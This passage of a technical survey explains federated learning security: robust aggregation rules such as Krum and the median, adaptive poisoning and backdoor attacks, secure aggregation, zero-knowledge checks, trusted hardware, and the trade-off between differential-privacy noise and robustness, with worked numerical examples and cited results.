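3. Use the update with the lowest score and discard the rest.

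With five clients and one attacker, Krum scores each update against its two nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the attacker's scores about 4,792, so Krum returns 1.0. The score includes only near neighbours because several attackers could otherwise send extreme values to drag the overall centre towards an accomplice's update. The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2.

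Krum discards most of the clients' updates, so practitioners usually prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Bulyan selects updates much as Krum does, then applies a variant of the trimmed mean to them.

### What robustness means

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the definition that is now standard. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f of them,

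‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average of the updates in S and the sum runs over that group. In words, the squared error in estimating the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. The condition covers every possible group because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. A smaller κ means a stronger guarantee.

In the example with five clients, the honest values have an average of 1.0 and a variance of 0.005. The plain mean misses that average by 9.8, and the attacker can make this error arbitrarily large without changing that variance. No finite κ can therefore bound the error in terms of the variance, so the plain mean isn't robust.

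With n clients, f of them attackers, no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). For ten clients, the minimum is 1/3 with two attackers and 2 with four, and no rule is robust with five. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after Blanchard and colleagues proposed it. By its formulas, Multi-Krum's best possible κ is between 1.3 and 4.4 when there are ten clients and two attackers and the rule averages eight updates.

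Allouah and colleagues also showed what κ means for training. Let G² be a limit on how much the honest clients' full gradients vary around their average. After enough steps, the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient, which would be zero at a perfect solution, is at most about

4κG²

If all honest clients have the same data, G is zero and attackers can't stop training from reaching a solution. If their data differ, some error may remain however long training continues, and no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)G². Allouah and colleagues reach that limit by replacing each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included, before applying a rule such as the median.

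A small κ can still allow a large error, because the definition uses the honest variance summed over all parameters, and modern models have a great many. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) compares the error with the variance in the single direction where the honest updates differ most. By this standard, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of 32,768 for a model with 2³⁰ (about a billion) parameters.

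Lee and colleagues' own rule, RandEigen, repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes outliers along it. The limit on its error doesn't grow with the number of parameters. The proof requires that fewer than one update in twelve be corrupted, although the rule also worked in tests with one in five corrupted. Lee and colleagues caution that an attack might reach its goal while barely moving the average in any one step, which no limit on the error per step rules out.

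### When honest clients look suspicious

Suppose three hospitals send 1 for some parameter and two children's hospitals send 5, and none of them is an attacker. The mean is 2.6, but the median is 1, so the children's hospitals have no effect on that parameter. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that median aggregation reduced accuracy on their word-prediction task from 19.3% to 16.2%, even without an attacker.

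In November 2026, Al-Masri's *FedTether* compared several rules using ten clients with different mixes of CIFAR-10 photographs. Three clients were Byzantine. In one attack, they shifted their updates slightly, within the normal spread. In the others, they reversed the signs of their updates or sent large random noise. The table gives the final accuracy, where guessing would score 10%.

| Rule | Small shift | Reversed signs | Random noise |
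|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

Under the small shift, an undefended server did better than one that used the median, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. Under random noise, the undefended model learned nothing. The trimmed mean failed there too, perhaps because it dropped fewer than three values from each end, though Al-Masri doesn't state how many.

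FedTether, Al-Masri's own rule, measures each update's distance from the median and reduces the weight only of clear outliers. If there are none, it gives the same result as the plain weighted average. But the attackers in these tests didn't coordinate or adapt to the defence, and Al-Masri leaves attackers who do either to future work.

The October 2026 survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* likewise finds that very different client data can severely weaken robust aggregation rules. It warns against comparing figures across studies, because the data mix, number of attackers and measure of success all vary. Differences in client data don't always help the attacker, as some backdoor attacks became less effective when the data differed more.

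### Attackers that adapt

Filtering relies on malicious updates looking unusual. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) tested nine robust rules against an attacker that adjusts its updates to resemble honest ones. The conditions favoured the defences because only one client in ten was malicious and all clients had similar data. The table shows how often a backdoor trigger produced the intended error on CIFAR-10.

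| Rule | Simple attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 18% | 29% |
| Krum | 3% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 1% | 83% |
| Bulyan | 1% | 82% |

The simple attack succeeded 51% of the time with plain averaging, so against the adaptive attacker Krum was worse than no defence. Krum adopts one client's update in full, so if it selects the attacker's update, it doesn't average that update with any others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had warned of this in 2018. The rules that best stopped the simple attack were also among those that failed worst against the adaptive one, so tests with simple attacks can mislead people choosing a defence.

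Attackers don't need to coordinate. Mouri and colleagues had each malicious client work alone, without seeing other clients' updates or knowing the server's rule, and still got past eight defences. They cite earlier estimates that an attacker typically needs about 20% of the clients, or 200,000 phones in a system of a million. Malware could infect that many phones without the attacker directing each one, but breaking into a fifth of the hospitals in a consortium would be much harder.

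Newer defences check for other signs of tampering. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, compress each update, measure the resulting distortion, and give less weight to updates with unusual distortion. With 9 malicious clients out of 25, their rule gave the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 tests and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the rest. These tests also used clients with similar data, and the attacks were designed only to lower accuracy.

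### NIST's separate circles

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, also separates the two fields. It shows the attacker's objectives for predictive models as three "disjointed circles", with poisoning under availability and integrity, and inference attacks under privacy alone.

The taxonomy places poisoning in the training stage and focuses on privacy attacks against deployed models, in which the attacker typically queries the model and studies its outputs. It points to cryptographic methods for confidentiality during training. A server that reconstructs a scan from a hospital's update fits this scheme poorly, because it attacks during training and doesn't need to query a finished model. The taxonomy includes reconstruction as a category, but the stage and means of access it assumes don't match most attacks on federated learning.

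Backdoors also fit imperfectly. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data, because the attacker must add the trigger to the input. But ordinary photos of green cars trigger Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to control the test data.

Separating the objectives of poisoning and inference makes precise guarantees possible. A proof about Krum needs only an honest server and a limit on the number of Byzantine clients, regardless of what anyone learns from the updates. A proof of differential privacy doesn't depend on whether the final model works well. An organisation can also tell which protection it needs by asking whether it distrusts the server, the other clients or both.

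Hospitals in a consortium may well distrust both the server and each other, but threat models that treat these risks separately hide how the defences conflict. Shome and Eiers explicitly exclude privacy attacks and a compromised server, and Lee and colleagues assume that whoever combines the updates is honest. Their defences against poisoning require the server to examine each client's update, which is the access a reconstruction attack needs and secure aggregation prevents. Noise added for privacy also interferes with these defences, because it makes honest updates vary more and false ones harder to recognise.

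Some attacks belong to more than one category. Hitaj and colleagues' attacker poisons the model with false labels to infer what another client's data look like. McGaughey and colleagues' attacker uses a form of membership inference to check whether the server accepted its last poisoned update. NIST's separate taxonomy for generative models lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy.

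A defence against poisoning can also make inference easier. If Krum selects an honest hospital's update, every member of the consortium that receives the old and new shared models can recover that update by subtraction. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that an attacker could then partly reconstruct the selected client's training data.

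## Secure aggregation hides the updates that poisoning defences inspect

With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates. This protects honest clients from inference attacks by the server, but it also hides malicious updates from defences such as Krum and the median, which need access to each update.

### Masks that cancel

In the standard design, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues described this design for Google's phone keyboard in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) and published it in full in 2017.

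Suppose three clients have updates of 3, 5 and 4 for some parameter. The first and second agree on the mask 7, the first and third on −4, and the second and third on 6. They send

3 + 7 − 4 = 6

5 − 7 + 6 = 4

4 + 4 − 6 = 2

The server adds these and gets 12, the true sum, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

If the masks were small, the server could still roughly estimate each update. In the real protocol, clients first clip their updates and round them to whole numbers. Arithmetic on these numbers wraps around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, and the protocol draws each mask uniformly at random from the whole range. A masked value is therefore equally likely to be any number in the range, whatever the update was.

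An update may have millions of entries, so each pair of clients agrees on a short key, and both use it to generate the same long list of masks. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that with 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, a client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking.

Phones often drop out in the middle of a round. If the third client disappears after agreeing on its masks, the other two values add up to 10 instead of 8, because −4 and 6 no longer have counterparts. To allow for this, each client splits its key into shares beforehand and gives one to every other client. The method, Shamir's secret sharing, sets the secret as the height of a random curve at x = 0 and gives each client another point on the curve. If the secret is 5 and the curve is the line 5 + 2x, the first three shares are 7, 9 and 11. Any two shares determine the line and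 therefore the secret, but a single share is compatible with every possible secret. A more complicated curve requires more shares. Once enough of the remaining clients send their shares, the server can rebuild the missing client's masks and use them to correct the total.

But the third client may only have been slow. If its masked value, 2, arrives after the others have revealed its masks, the server can remove the masks and read the update, 4. Each client therefore also adds a private mask and distributes shares of it. For each client, the remaining clients reveal either the pairwise masks, if it dropped out, or the private mask, if it delivered its update, but never both.

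A dishonest server could collect both kinds of share by telling some clients that the third client had dropped out and others that it had not. Bonawitz and colleagues counter this by requiring shares from two thirds of the clients instead of just over half. The full protocol also has a round of consistency checks before the unmasking. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) lists these checks as the fourth of five rounds.

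### What the sum still reveals

If an update shows which words a user typed, the sum of many updates shows that at least one person in the group typed a given word, but not who. This is harmless for a common word, but it may be enough to identify someone if the word is an unusual surname or the name of a rare disease.

Summing clients' updates makes many attacks harder. FedLeak, for example, stopped working when the server saw only the combined update of three clients. But Melis and colleagues inferred properties of clients' data from combined updates, and Shrikanth and colleagues recovered whole sentences from them. Secure aggregation also doesn't protect the shared model, which an attacker can test to infer whether a particular record was in the training data.

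The protection depends on how many honest clients are in the group. If some clients collude with the server and share their updates, the server can subtract these from the total to get the sum of the honest clients' updates (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, *EIFFeL*, 2021). If the server controls nine of ten participants through fake accounts, it learns the tenth client's exact update. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Google's proposal to use trusted hardware instead, gives this vulnerability to fake participants, known as a Sybil attack, as one of its reasons.

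A server could also choose groups that differ by one client. Suppose it sends the same model to ten hospitals in one round and to nine of them in the next. If each hospital computes a FedSGD gradient on its whole dataset, the server can subtract the second sum from the first to get the tenth hospital's gradient.

A malicious server can undermine secure aggregation through the model as well. Fowl and colleagues used brightness bins to isolate one photograph from an average over 16,384, and in principle the same method works on an average over many clients. The server can also send different clients different models, so that the neurons in some layer fire only for the target client's records. The other clients' gradients for that layer are then zero, and the sum is the target's gradient.

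Phones have no independent way to recognise one another, so they exchange keys through the server. A malicious server can substitute its own keys and pose to each phone as all the others. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this risk because the protocol still protects against anything short of an active attack by the server. They add that outsiders could audit the small piece of code that handles the key exchange. An intruder who breaks into the server after the key exchange gains nothing, even from a complete record of past messages.

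### The outlier disappears into the sum

In the earlier example, four honest clients sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 and an attacker sent 50. With secure aggregation, the server learns only that the sum is 54. Five clients who each sent 10.8 would have produced the same sum. The server may notice that the sum is strange and abandon the round, but it can't tell which client to exclude, so the attacker can stop training by sending 50 in every round. If the attacker sends 2 instead, the sum is 6, which doesn't look strange.

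*SAFELearning* (2021) also says that encrypting the local models "allows the attacker to submit any erroneous parameters". Masks cancel when the server adds the updates, but not when it sorts them for a median or measures the distances that Krum needs.

Nie, Li and colleagues demonstrated the opposite problem in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), where updates left visible for a poisoning defence can reveal training data. They tested FLTrust, a defence in which the server trains a reference model on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to the reference model's update. They ran the gradient-matching attack of Zhu, Liu and Han on the updates that the server inspects and recovered training images. Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues point out in *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable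 Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) that robust aggregation rules in general have this weakness.

### Proving that an update is small

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update meets a condition without revealing anything else about the update. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds such proofs to secure aggregation to show that each update's norm does not exceed a fixed bound.

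The client first publishes a commitment to each number in its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that nobody can read the number but the client can't change it later. A common form, the Pedersen commitment, is mG + oH, where m is the number, o is random, and G and H are public elements of a mathematical group. These commitments can be added without opening them:

(3G + o₁H) + (5G + o₂H) = 8G + (o₁ + o₂)H

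The result is a commitment to 8, the sum of the two numbers. This property suits masks that cancel in a sum. The client then attaches a proof that the committed numbers respect the bound. The proof's length grows only logarithmically with the number of values it covers.

A length bound works well against the scaled updates of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Lycklama and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round, and on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 40. Without a bound, one malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or 100 for the photographs. With bounds of 4 and 5, the attack failed even when the attacker adapted to the bound. A bound of 5 also stopped an attacker who took part in every round from making the model label green cars as birds, and it hardly reduced the model's accuracy.

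But a limit on size doesn't rule out a small harmful update. The updates (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5, so a server that allows lengths up to 5 accepts both, even though the second undoes the first.

Lycklama and colleagues found that bounds are of limited use against backdoors on rare inputs. In their examples, the attacker wanted the model to classify European-style handwritten 7s as 1s and photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Few or no honest clients have such images, so their updates don't undo the attacker's changes, and small changes repeated over many rounds are enough to plant the backdoor. This is hard to prevent by limiting what the model can learn, because good models need to memorise rare cases. Lycklama and colleagues also assumed in their tests that the attacker controls less than 5% of the clients in a round.

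### Other checks on a hidden update

The system that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues built, EIFFeL, can enforce any public test that a program can apply to one update using additions and multiplications. Clients check each other's updates without seeing them:

1. Each client splits its update and a proof of validity into shares, and gives one to every other client. If up to m clients may be malicious, it takes m + 1 shares to rebuild anything.
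2. The other clients check the proof using their shares and report to the server.
3. The server uses the overlap between many groups of m + 1 clients to correct false reports, and rejects updates that fail.
4. Each client adds up its shares of the accepted updates, and the server rebuilds only their sum.

The last step works because Shamir shares can be added. If one client hides 5 with shares of 7, 9 and 11 and another hides 3 with shares of 4, 5 and 6, the sums of their shares are 11, 14 and 17. These lie on the line 8 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is 8, the sum of 5 and 3.

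EIFFeL removes bad updates and continues training, so an attacker can't stop it by spoiling every round. It keeps updates private even from a malicious server, but relies on the server to enforce the test honestly, which is reasonable because the server's operator wants a working model. It can correct false reports only if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. With 100 clients, 10 of them poisoning, one round of training on MNIST digits took 2.4 seconds. However, every client sends every other client a share the same length as the update, which would be a heavy burden for phones training large models.

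The test can depend only on one update and public values. Krum doesn't meet this condition because it scores each update by its distance from the others, which are secret. FLTrust's comparison meets it if the server publishes its reference model.

BPFL, a system by Nie and colleagues, uses a reference model this way. Each client proves that its model is close to the reference in both distance and direction, which excludes a reversed update that a length bound would accept. The server needs its own clean dataset that represents the clients' data well, or it will reject honest clients whose data differ from it.

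BPFL's privacy protection is weaker than Nie and colleagues suggest. Every client adds the same secret mask r to its model. The server can therefore subtract one masked model from another:

(w₁ + r) − (w₂ + r) = w₁ − w₂

This gives the server the exact difference between two clients' models. After one FedSGD step, that difference combines the gradients of both clients' records, so an attacker could try the methods that separate records within a batch. If one client reveals r to the server, it also exposes all the others. Nie and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the server doesn't collude with clients.

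### Robust rules on encrypted or combined updates

Other systems compute a robust rule without decrypting the updates. Some use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Others use secure multi-party computation, in which several parties hold pieces of each number and calculate together. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists examples of both: BREA and ByzSecAgg use multi-party computation to select updates in the style of Multi-Krum, and ShieldFL uses homomorphic encryption to compare the directions of updates.

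Both techniques handle addition efficiently but comparison inefficiently. An ordinary program can stop comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs, but a program working on secret numbers must process every digit, because stopping early would reveal something about them. It also can't visibly act differently depending on the result. Computing the median requires sorting, which involves many such comparisons. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, so with 100 clients and a million parameters, one round involves 4,950 distances and about five billion squared differences. Lycklama and colleagues consider general methods of this kind too resource-intensive to be practical.

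This takes less work with two servers that don't share what they know. A client with an update of 5 can send 12 to one server and −7 to the other. Neither number alone reveals the update, but the servers can jointly check or combine updates. If they share their numbers, they can read every update. Lycklama and colleagues consider this arrangement hard to achieve in practice, and a phone user can't verify that two companies are keeping their promise not to share.

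*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) suggests a compromise in which the server randomly assigns clients to buckets, averages the updates in each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages. With secure aggregation inside each bucket, the server sees only the averages.

Smaller buckets help against poisoning, but they hide each honest client's update among fewer others. Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious. With buckets of five, about eight of the 20 buckets will contain an attacker on average, and a median can still work. With buckets of ten, about seven of the ten buckets will contain one, and the median may fail. The method also assumes that the server follows the protocol and controls no clients, since a server with four fake clients in a bucket of five could read the fifth client's update.

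Group testing extends this idea to finding the attacker. Laboratories use it to screen blood samples in pools, so that one negative result clears many people. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) describes FedGT as using group testing to identify malicious clients under secure aggregation. The method places each client in several overlapping groups and tests each group's combined update. Suppose there is one attacker among four clients. If the group of clients 1 and 2 fails the test, and so does the group of clients 1 and 3, the attacker is client 1, the only client in both groups.

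Overlapping groups can reveal individual updates, though. With the updates 3, 5 and 4 from the masking example, the three pairs have sums of 8, 7 and 9. Adding the first two sums, subtracting the third and halving the result gives 3, the first client's update. A designer therefore has to choose groups that make attackers identifiable without letting the server solve for individual updates.

### A proof that the server followed the rule

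The system that Lesaignoux and colleagues presented in September 2026 is "end-to-end" because it proves every step of a robust aggregation rule, but the server still receives all the updates unencrypted. The proofs let clients and outside auditors check that the server didn't leave out a hospital or alter the result.

The server scores each client by the cosine similarity between its update and the average update, excludes clients that score below a threshold, and averages the remaining updates. Clients publish commitments to their updates beforehand, and the server proves that it computed the scores and the average and applied the threshold correctly. The public record doesn't show which clients the server excluded, or how many. This also keeps attackers from learning how close they came to the threshold.

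Lesaignoux and colleagues chose this rule because it takes little computation to prove, but it defended about as well as the median. Averaged over six attacks, three datasets and different shares of attackers, its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than in training without an attack. The drop was 2.8 points for the median, 4.1 for Krum and 1.8 for FLAegis, an earlier method from the same research that is impractical to prove. The rule's proofs take minutes to produce and check and occupy hundreds of megabytes, which might suit a hospital consortium but not a network of phones.

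Lesaignoux and colleagues thus solve a different problem from the conflict between privacy and inspection. They explicitly leave privacy from the server aside because combining all three goals was too much for one paper, but they expect some of their techniques to carry over.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The processor signs a statement identifying the program running there, which clients can check before they send anything. A server could run Krum on unencrypted updates inside a TEE and release only the new model. SEAR, which Lesaignoux and colleagues list among systems that combine privacy and robustness, uses a TEE in this way.

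Hardware can protect the client's side too. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Intel's OpenFL can run training in TEEs on the clients' machines, so the server can confirm which code produced an update before accepting it. This prevents a client from writing a false update by hand, but a hospital could still relabel its scans before the training program reads them.

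TEEs also need much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) reports that a zero-knowledge proof that a model was trained with privacy protection can take over 1,000 times as much computation as the training, even for a model with ten million parameters. It describes the overhead of TEEs as modest.

Using trusted execution environments (TEEs) requires trust in the chip makers. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes the company's guarantees as "subject to the correctness of" TEEs from AMD, Intel and others. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known security limitations. For example, an operator may learn something from side channels, such as how long a computation takes, without reading the protected memory.

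| Approach | What it checks | What the server's operator sees | What clients must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation alone | Nothing about the updates | The sum | An honest key exchange and enough honest clients |
| RoFL | The length of each update | The sum | The same |
| EIFFeL | Any public test of a single update | The sum of accepted updates | That fewer than about a third of clients are malicious |
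| Buckets with secure aggregation | The average of each bucket | Every bucket's average | That the server follows the protocol and controls no clients |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | The direction of each update, and the server's own work | Every update | The server, to keep updates private |
| Trusted hardware | Whatever the approved program checks | The program's output | The chip maker and the people who review the program |

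### What Google uses now

In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google described training its phone keyboard with a combination of federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy, and expected TEEs to play a larger role in future. Three years later, Daly and colleagues at Google report that Gboard models now train on a new system built around TEEs. In the old system, phones computed gradients, and secure aggregation, later in a newer version called Willow, hid them from the server. In the new one, phones upload the training data themselves in encrypted form:

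1. The phone checks a public log that lists the key-management software and the exact programs that may process its data.
2. It encrypts the data with a key tied to those programs and uploads the result.
3. The key-management service, which itself runs in TEEs, gives the decryption key only to a TEE that is running an approved program.
4. That program trains the model on many people's data and releases only results with noise added for privacy.

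Google still calls this federated learning under a definition it proposed in 2024, which is based on clients' control over their data rather than where the computation happens. Meta's Papaya system, described in 2022, uses TEEs more conservatively. Phones still compute the gradients, and a TEE on the server combines them.

Google's reasons were partly practical. In 38 days of training a Japanese keyboard model, the old system used data from only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, because many were never selected or were interrupted. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a trial with 3.5 million phones in each group, the new English model matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people corrected its suggestions. Its privacy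 budget, which measures how much the model can reveal about one device, was a third as large. The largest model trained so far has ten million parameters, far fewer than modern language models have.

If the hardware works, Google's staff never see a gradient from any phone, so they can't run a reconstruction attack on one. If it fails, an attacker may get the typed text directly. Google limits this risk by making the keys expire, but the key service enforces the expiry only on a best-effort basis.

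The program in the TEE computes the gradients, so a malicious phone can no longer write its own update, but the phone can still upload false text. The same program could screen the text or apply a robust rule to the gradients without showing either to Google. Daly and colleagues report no tests of the system against poisoning.

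## Privacy noise and robust aggregation

Differential privacy limits what the sum of the updates and the finished model reveal, usually by adding random noise. Secure aggregation doesn't limit what the sum reveals, and trusted hardware doesn't by itself limit what the model reveals. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) points out that banks and hospitals may need differential privacy together with a defence against poisoning, because they can't fully trust the server or one another. But the noise can weaken that defence.

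### The definition

A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65, so if a result has a probability of 10% when a patient's scan isn't in the data, its probability is at most about 16.5% when the scan is. This limit holds even if an observer knows every other record.

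Training programs usually meet the definition in two steps. First, the client clips the gradient of each record to a maximum length C:

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The client then averages the clipped gradients over its batch of b records, so replacing one record can move the average by at most 2C/b. Second, the client adds an independent, normally distributed random number to each entry. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, give the standard deviation this requires:

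s = (2C/(bε)) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

With C = 1, a batch of 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, s is about 0.19.

The noise is only meaningful in proportion to C, so adding it without clipping guarantees nothing.

The formula covers one round. By the simplest rule, the ε values of successive rounds add up, so 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.5 give a total of 500. Tighter accounting gives smaller totals, but keeping the total fixed still requires noise that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

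### Who adds the noise, and what it protects

In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending its update, so the privacy guarantee holds even against the server. In central differential privacy, a trusted server collects exact updates and adds noise once, to the combined result, which protects clients only from people who see the model.

A trusted server can add much less noise than clients adding their own. If 100 clients each add noise of 0.19 per parameter, the noise partly cancels in the average, leaving about 0.019. The server could give the same privacy guarantee by adding noise of 0.0019 to the average, because one record moves the average of 100 clients' gradients only a hundredth as far as it moves its own client's gradient.

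The definition above protects single records. Client-level (or user-level) privacy compares datasets that differ in everything one client holds. Replacing a client's whole batch can move its clipped gradient by 2 instead of 0.02, so the noise in the example has to be 100 times larger. Phones usually need client-level protection, since nearly everything on a phone concerns one person, and a trusted server can spread the added noise across thousands of phones. In a hospital, record-level protection may be enough for a patient with a single record, but it doesn't hide facts about the patients as a group, which property inference can reveal.

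### What the guarantee means for inference attacks

Membership inference means trying to tell D from D′, so the definition directly limits how well it can work. When ε is 0.5, an attack that wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 1.65% of members. At the same ε, if a record is equally likely to be in the data or not, an attacker can guess correctly at most about 62% of the time.

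At ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer limits an attack that wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members. Real attacks may still fail at this setting, as the best attack in NIST's exercise on soybean genes did.

Reconstruction is harder, so a weaker guarantee can still rule it out. Suppose a record contains a random nine-digit patient number that appears nowhere else. If the record is not in the training data, a guess is right one time in a billion. If it is, then with ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the chance that an attacker recovers the number is at most about three in 100,000. This limit is much weaker for a diagnosis with only a few possible values, which the attacker might have guessed anyway.

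In *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023) write that noise makes gradient inversion ineffective. They don't bound what an attacker could recover. The claim can't hold for every amount of noise, because Kalikman and colleagues recovered most of a short passage from unclipped gradients with a little noise added.

### How noise hides false updates

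In the example, the noise is about 0.19 per parameter. Over a million parameters, its length is √1,000,000 times that, or about 194, while the gradient's length is at most 1. Plain averaging can still make progress because the noise along the gradient's direction is only about 0.19, and the rest tends to cancel over many clients and rounds.

Rules that compare whole updates do much worse. Two honest clients with the same gradient send updates about 274 apart, which is 194 times √2. If a malicious client adds no noise and sends the gradient reversed and 100 times too long, its update is only about 219 from each honest one. Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours, so it would choose the malicious one. A server could reject updates with suspiciously little noise, but Krum doesn't check for this.

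The median has a similar problem. If ten of 100 clients send extreme values, they can shift the median of each parameter by about 0.027, while a typical gradient entry is only about 0.001. Random noise averages out over many rounds, but the attackers can push against the gradient in every round.

Guerraoui and colleagues made the conflict precise for a family of rules whose guarantees depend on how much honest updates vary. Let G be the update of a randomly chosen honest client and E[G] its average, the true gradient. The rules are guaranteed to work if

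√(E‖G − E[G]‖²) / ‖E[G]‖ ≤ k

where k depends on the rule, the number of clients n and the number of malicious clients f. For minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, k is (n − f)/(√8 · f). With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, that is about 3.2.

Privacy noise adds d·s² under the square root, where d is the number of parameters. In the example, this makes the left side at least 194, about 60 times too large. The noise is inversely proportional to the batch size, so each client would need batches of about 6,100 records instead of 100.

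Guerraoui and colleagues calculate that ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, would need batches of more than 5,000 samples. That figure is the square root of the number of parameters, d. With the constants from the example, the required batch size would be about 31,000. The alternative to larger batches is to tolerate a smaller share of malicious clients, and that share has to shrink as models grow.

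### What failing the condition proves

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet it loses a guarantee, but attacks on it may not succeed.

Guerraoui and colleagues tested the conflict between privacy noise and robust aggregation on a phishing-detection model with only 69 parameters. Five of the 11 clients were malicious. With batches of 50, training still worked under noise alone or attacks alone, but the defence gave clearly less protection when the two were combined. With batches of 500, which take ten times the computation per step, training with both noise and attacks reached the same accuracy as training with neither.

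In a second paper, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), the same group showed that no rule can meet the condition throughout training once clients add any noise, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero near a solution while the noise doesn't. They therefore relaxed the condition to apply only while the gradient is longer than some threshold η. Training then reaches an approximate solution, with an error that depends on η.

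The experiments covered 2,295 training runs on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using a network of 79,510 parameters. Except under the mildest threats, clients needed batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy that private training without attackers reached with batches of about 50. In the hardest setting on the clothing pictures, with six of 15 clients malicious and ε = 0.05 per round, accuracy stayed well below 60% even with batches of 1,500, compared with 84 to 85% for the same network without noise or attackers. But some runs learned reasonably well despite violating the relaxed condition, which confirms that the condition is stricter than necessary.

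The attack that did the most damage shifts false updates by a small multiple of the honest updates' spread. Noise widens that spread, so the attacker can shift the false updates further without making them stand out.

### The trilemma

A conflict between particular rules and noise might disappear with a better rule. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that some of it can't. They assume that each of n clients holds m records and adds its own protection against a curious server, and that f clients may be malicious. G² is again the limit on how much the honest clients' gradients vary. For any algorithm that is both private at record level and robust, the remaining error in the worst case is at least of the order of

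d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

ignoring logarithmic factors. The error is how far the final loss on the honest clients' data exceeds the best possible loss. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the last is the cost of robustness alone. The middle term is an extra cost of having both.

The extra error arises because the server can't tell which clients are honest, so a robust algorithm's result has to be close to the average of every possible group of n − f clients. The result must therefore depend noticeably on individual clients' data, and more so as f grows, but privacy limits that dependence.

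For large models, this unavoidable extra error is small. The ratio of the middle term to the first is f/d, so with ten malicious clients and a million parameters, the extra error is a hundred-thousandth of the error from privacy alone. The choice of aggregation rule matters much more. The best known guarantee for the median has an additional factor of d in the middle term, which makes that term f times the error from privacy alone instead of f/d times.

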